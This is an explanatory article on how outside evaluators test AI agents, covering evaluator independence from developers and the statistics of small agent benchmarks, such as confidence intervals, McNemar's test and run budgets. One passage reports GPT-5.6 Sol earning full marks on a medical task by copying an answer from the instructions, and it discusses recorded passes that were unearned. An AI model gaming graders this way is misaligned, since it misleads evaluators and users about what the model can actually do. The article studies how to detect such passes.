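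Anthropic prefers to compare outside evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison supports giving evaluators desks and internal access. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas bank examiners answer to a public authority and a bank can't replace them with a friendlier team.

### Depth and independence

The deepest access usually makes an evaluator dependent on the developer. ShellBench's researchers could publish Astra's success rate without OpenAI's consent, but they could not test the harness in dots. Apollo may learn why a model misbehaved but have to withhold part of the evidence.

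Refusing payment from developers removes one source of pressure on an evaluator. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for its evaluation work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it still depends on developers for future access.

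METR's dealings with Anthropic suggest that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access. Five months after METR found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not support its conclusion, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. Anthropic might still react differently to a finding that it should withdraw a profitable product.

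Employees can also be reluctant to talk. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed argued that the November agreements made it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they might make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor, even one on the approved list.

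Better publication terms can protect evaluators' independence without reducing the depth of their access. In July, METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. By November, Apollo and Transluce had secured the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. This does little harm to OpenAI, because an evaluator can report that a section is missing without revealing its contents.

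A developer that wants to find and fix faults may get most of the benefit from a confidential review by people who can read its code. If it wants to use the review to reassure customers, the evaluator should be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion and to say what the developer refused to show. An evaluator with full access but no such freedom may be less useful to the public than one who has seen only the finished product.

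## How much can a test with limited access establish?

An outside reviewer with only a subscription can prove that an agent sometimes fails, because one recorded failure is enough. Estimating how often it fails takes many more runs. Suppose the reviewer gives an agent three tasks and it completes all three. That result is consistent with a true success rate of 100%, but also with one as low as 29%, since an agent with that rate would still complete three tasks in a row about one time in 40.

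### What small numbers allow

The 29% is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If a tester calculated such an interval after every test, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For a large test, the calculation usually starts with the standard error, which measures how far a score tends to stray from the true rate by chance:

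standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, its measured success rate of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 50% to 70%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

The formula is unreliable for small tests. After three successes in three tasks, it gives a standard error of zero, as though the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with known true rates and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which works with few tasks and is less conservative than the exact method behind the 29%. Arawjo (2026),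 in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score.

| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 44–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 72–100% |
| 3 of 20 | 3–38% | 5–36% |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% | 50–69% |

The third row matches Answer.AI's month with Devin. The team could fairly conclude that Devin would fail most tasks like these, but could not tell whether it would complete one in ten or one in three. The intervals account only for chance, not for a faulty grader or for tasks that differ from the reader's own.

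Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The exact cutoff is a matter of judgment, but a reviewer who tests an agent on a dozen tasks would do better to describe each result than to publish a percentage.

A clean record is weaker evidence than a recorded failure. If an agent makes no unauthorised purchases in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate still extends to 3.6%. A tester would need about 370 clean runs to bring that upper limit below 1%.

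### More tasks or more repeats?

Repeating the same tasks does not replace having more of them. The researchers behind *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks and split the variation in its scores into two parts. Differences between tasks had a variance of 0.143, while differences between runs of the same task had a variance of only 0.040. With T tasks and R runs of each, the standard error of the average score is:

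standard error = √(0.143 / T + 0.040 / (T × R))

Extra repeats reduce only the second term.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, five runs each | 100 | 8.7 points |
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | 3.9 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 1.9 points |

Running each of 100 tasks five times costs five times as much as running each once, but lowers the standard error by less than half a point. Another agent would have different variances, but the variance between tasks would usually still be the larger term if the tasks varied widely in difficulty.

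Close variants of one task, such as the groups of four in MacAgentBench, don't count as fully separate tasks, because an agent that fails one variant is more likely to fail the others. Bowyer and colleagues found that confidence intervals were too narrow when testers ignored such groups.

Repeated runs are more useful to someone who cares about a fixed set of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Executive Gov explains that benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar ones. A company with 20 recurring chores needs only benchmark accuracy on those chores, so only the variation between runs matters. Repeated runs are also necessary for measuring pass^k.

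### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agent A completes 62 of 100 tasks and agent B completes 50 of the same 100. A reader who sees only the totals has to treat them as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = 0.070, or 7 points

The 12-point gap has a 95% interval from about −2 to 26 points. Its p-value is about 0.09, meaning two equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, so the comparison is inconclusive.

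The tester has more information, because the records show which tasks each agent completed:

| | B succeeded | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | 46 | 16 |
| A failed | 4 | 34 |

The agents had the same result on 80 tasks, so those tasks don't help separate them. They differed on the other 20, of which A completed 16 and B completed four. If the agents were equally good, each of these 20 tasks would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, would be about 0.01, so A's lead is probably real.

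This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used a common approximation, in which b and c are the numbers of tasks on which only one side succeeded:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (16 − 4)² / 20 = 7.2

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. For small tests, Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 here. The paired 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 3 to 20 points, so the lead might be too small to justify a higher price.

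Pairing helps here because the agents mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. If they had differed on 60 tasks, split 36 to 24, the totals would still have been 62 and 50, but χ² would have been only 2.4 and the p-value about 0.12. Readers can't tell these cases apart from totals alone, which is a good reason for developers to publish the result of every task.

When each task is run several times, McNemar's test can compare how many tasks each agent completes every time. But it doesn't detect smaller improvements, such as a rise from one success in three runs to two. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task. With clearer instructions, Kimi K2.5 solved a net of only nine more tasks in every run, which could have been chance, but its successes per task rose significantly.

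Testing many agents can also produce apparent differences by chance. In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer tries eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs. Even if all 40 were equally good, comparing every pair at a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 39 apparent differences. A tester should choose the main comparison in advance or correct for the number of pairs.

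### A procedure for a fixed budget

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators guidance that also suits a small trial. It advises them to define what they want to measure before they start, match the conditions of real use, and document every change to the test and its effect. It does not formally cover agent tests, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

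The tester should fix the tasks and success criteria before the test begins. They could list last month's office chores and draw 100 at random, to avoid picking tasks that favour one agent. The list should include the starting files, the conditions for success and the rules for excluding a run. Trying a few spare tasks first can reveal unclear criteria.

**Divide the runs.** With a budget of 200 runs per agent, a reasonable plan would be:

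| Purpose | Tasks | Runs of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate and compare success rates | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Measure consistency | 20 of the 100, chosen at random | 4 more | 80 |
| Look for updates several weeks later | The same 20 | 1 more | 20 |

Both agents should attempt each task on the same day, so that changes to a website affect them equally. The main score should use only the first run of each task, because otherwise the 20 repeated tasks would count more than the others. A tester with a smaller budget should cut repeat runs before cutting tasks.

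The trust-layer researchers could use their logs to tell service faults from agent failures, but someone testing a finished product may see only an error message. A workable rule is to allow one new attempt after an explicit server or account error and count every other failure against the agent.

The tester should then publish two success rates, one excluding service faults and one including them. Suppose 100 runs include 60 successes, 32 agent failures and eight service faults that also stopped the second attempt. The agent succeeded in 65% of the 92 runs without a service fault, and the customer got a result in 60% of all runs. Excluding faults can overstate an agent's success rate if long, difficult tasks crash more often.

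**Rerunning some tasks later can help show whether the agent has changed.** Suppose the agent completed ten of the 20 repeated tasks in all five early runs, and a month later it fails three of those ten. An unchanged agent with a 95% success rate on each task would fail three or more only about 1% of the time. An update is a likely explanation, but the tester should first do the three tasks by hand in case a website has changed. Twenty reruns are too few to detect a small change in the agent.

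A person can grade a few hundred short tasks, but a larger test may need a model judge. If the judge is slightly more lenient with one agent, extra runs will make the false difference look more certain. Arawjo found that the risk of such false findings with rating scales was highest when the judge's agreement with people was about 0.80–0.90, a level researchers often call "almost perfect".

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human grades to estimate and correct the judge's bias. Suppose a judge passes 62 of 100 runs, and a person regrades a random 25 of them and passes two fewer than the judge did. The judge's pass rate in that sample was eight points too high, so a simple correction lowers the estimated success rate from 62% to 54%. The interval must also widen, because 25 runs give only a rough estimate of the bias.

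### Can a recorded success be believed?

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* applies four checks to each recorded pass:

1. Does the benchmark's grader still pass the saved output?
2. Can each answer be traced to a calculation or source in the log?
3. Does the agent's claim of success match the regraded result?
4. Do five runs of the task all get the same kind of result (a pass, a partial score or a fail)?

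In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks, and the grader passed the output again. But the agent had copied an answer from the instructions instead of computing it as required, and its five repeat runs scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The run therefore failed the second and fourth checks.

Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) on Agents' Last Exam cleared all four checks, compared with 76 of 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench. Inconsistent results were the main problem on Terminal-Bench, while more passes failed the first two checks on Agents' Last Exam.

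The other passes weren't necessarily false. Ten of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam failed automatically because the researchers couldn't rerun the grader offline. The fourth check is also so strict that a quite reliable agent would often fail it. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

The researchers' own results show that five runs can't firmly establish whether a task is stable. They tested Sonnet 4.6 in two campaigns with the same settings. Its results were inconsistent on 25.3% of 87 tasks in the first campaign and on 46.0% of 50 of those tasks in the second. At the first campaign's rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks would have been inconsistent, but 23 were.

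One of the 19 trusted passes is wrong. A Gemini model's run had a recorded score of 1, but all five repeats scored 0. The run passed the fourth check because the repeats agreed with one another. Requiring them to match the recorded score as well would leave 18 trusted passes. Reporting "0 of 5 repeats succeeded" would be more useful than calling the task stable.

The second check can miss unearned answers when an agent's script writes them. Researchers tested it by inserting correct answers into runs that it had previously cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 cases in which the answer had no source, but only two of 45 in which executed code had written the answer. They also checked by hand all 63 runs by Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol that it had flagged on Agents' Last Exam, and found every flag correct. A flagged run is therefore probably unearned, but the check can also clear unearned runs.

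Someone testing a finished product can still use most of this approach by comparing the agent's claim with the result, repeating the task, and applying their own grader to the saved file. The second check needs a record of the agent's steps, which users of Claude Duet's preview, for example, could not see.

### What a report must state

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". Arawjo cites a finding that just 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. An outsider's report should give the number of successes and attempts, the interval and the following details:

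| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Date | The first and last days of testing, and the dates of any reruns |
| Version | The model and product versions, or the fact that the product did not show them |
| Subscription | The plan, the country and any usage limits reached |
| Harness | Its name and version, with the tools, permissions and connected accounts |
| Effort | The reasoning setting, or "default" if the tester could not choose |
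| Step budget | The limit on steps or time, and how many runs reached it |
| Human help | Every login, approval, hint and correction |
| Exclusions | Each run left out, the reason, and the score if it counts as a failure |
| Cost | The total cost and the cost per completed task |
| Logs | The instructions, the result of each task, and recordings or transcripts without private data |

Human help is easy to leave out of a report because it can seem trivial. If Newton had reported that Operator filled the grocery basket without saying who logged in and selected the shop, the agent would have looked more independent than it was.

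*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar but more formal record for agents at banks and other financial firms. The record identifies the model, harness, tools, login permissions, operating environment, responsible owner and time of the test. It also has an expiry date and lists the changes that would make its claim invalid. The paper is a working draft, and the proposal still has to be shown to work in practice.

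An expiry rule would suit product reviews too. A reviewer could state that a new model or tool makes the success rate out of date, but a change in button colour does not. Since a subscriber may never learn about some updates, it also helps to give the date of the last successful rerun.

### From an API test to a finished product

A test through an API uses the tester's harness, while a customer gets the developer's harness, safeguards and settings. Some conclusions survive that change better than others:

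| Finding in the API test | What it suggests about the product |
|---|---|
| The model completed a task | The model has the necessary ability, but the product may block the task or lack a tool |
| The model failed a task | The same task is worth trying in the product, which may handle it better |
| One model was far ahead in several harnesses | It will probably lead in similar products too |
| Two models were a few points apart | Their order in the products is unknown |
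| The model succeeded in 62% of runs | The product's success rate could be higher or lower |
| The model took no harmful actions | The product still needs its own test, especially if it has access to real accounts |

Cost, speed and consistency don't carry over reliably either, because they depend on the harness. Safety needs a separate test. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, an agent with read-only access to a test system poses a different risk from the same product with full access to a live one.

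A tester with both API access and a subscription can check how well an API result carries over to the product by running, say, 30 of the same tasks there. Suppose the API agent completes eight tasks that the product fails, and the product completes one that the API agent fails. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is fairly good evidence that the product does worse on such tasks. If the split is three to two instead, the tester has found no clear difference, but 30 tasks are too few to show that the two perform equally well, because the result would still fit a 15-point advantage for the API agent.
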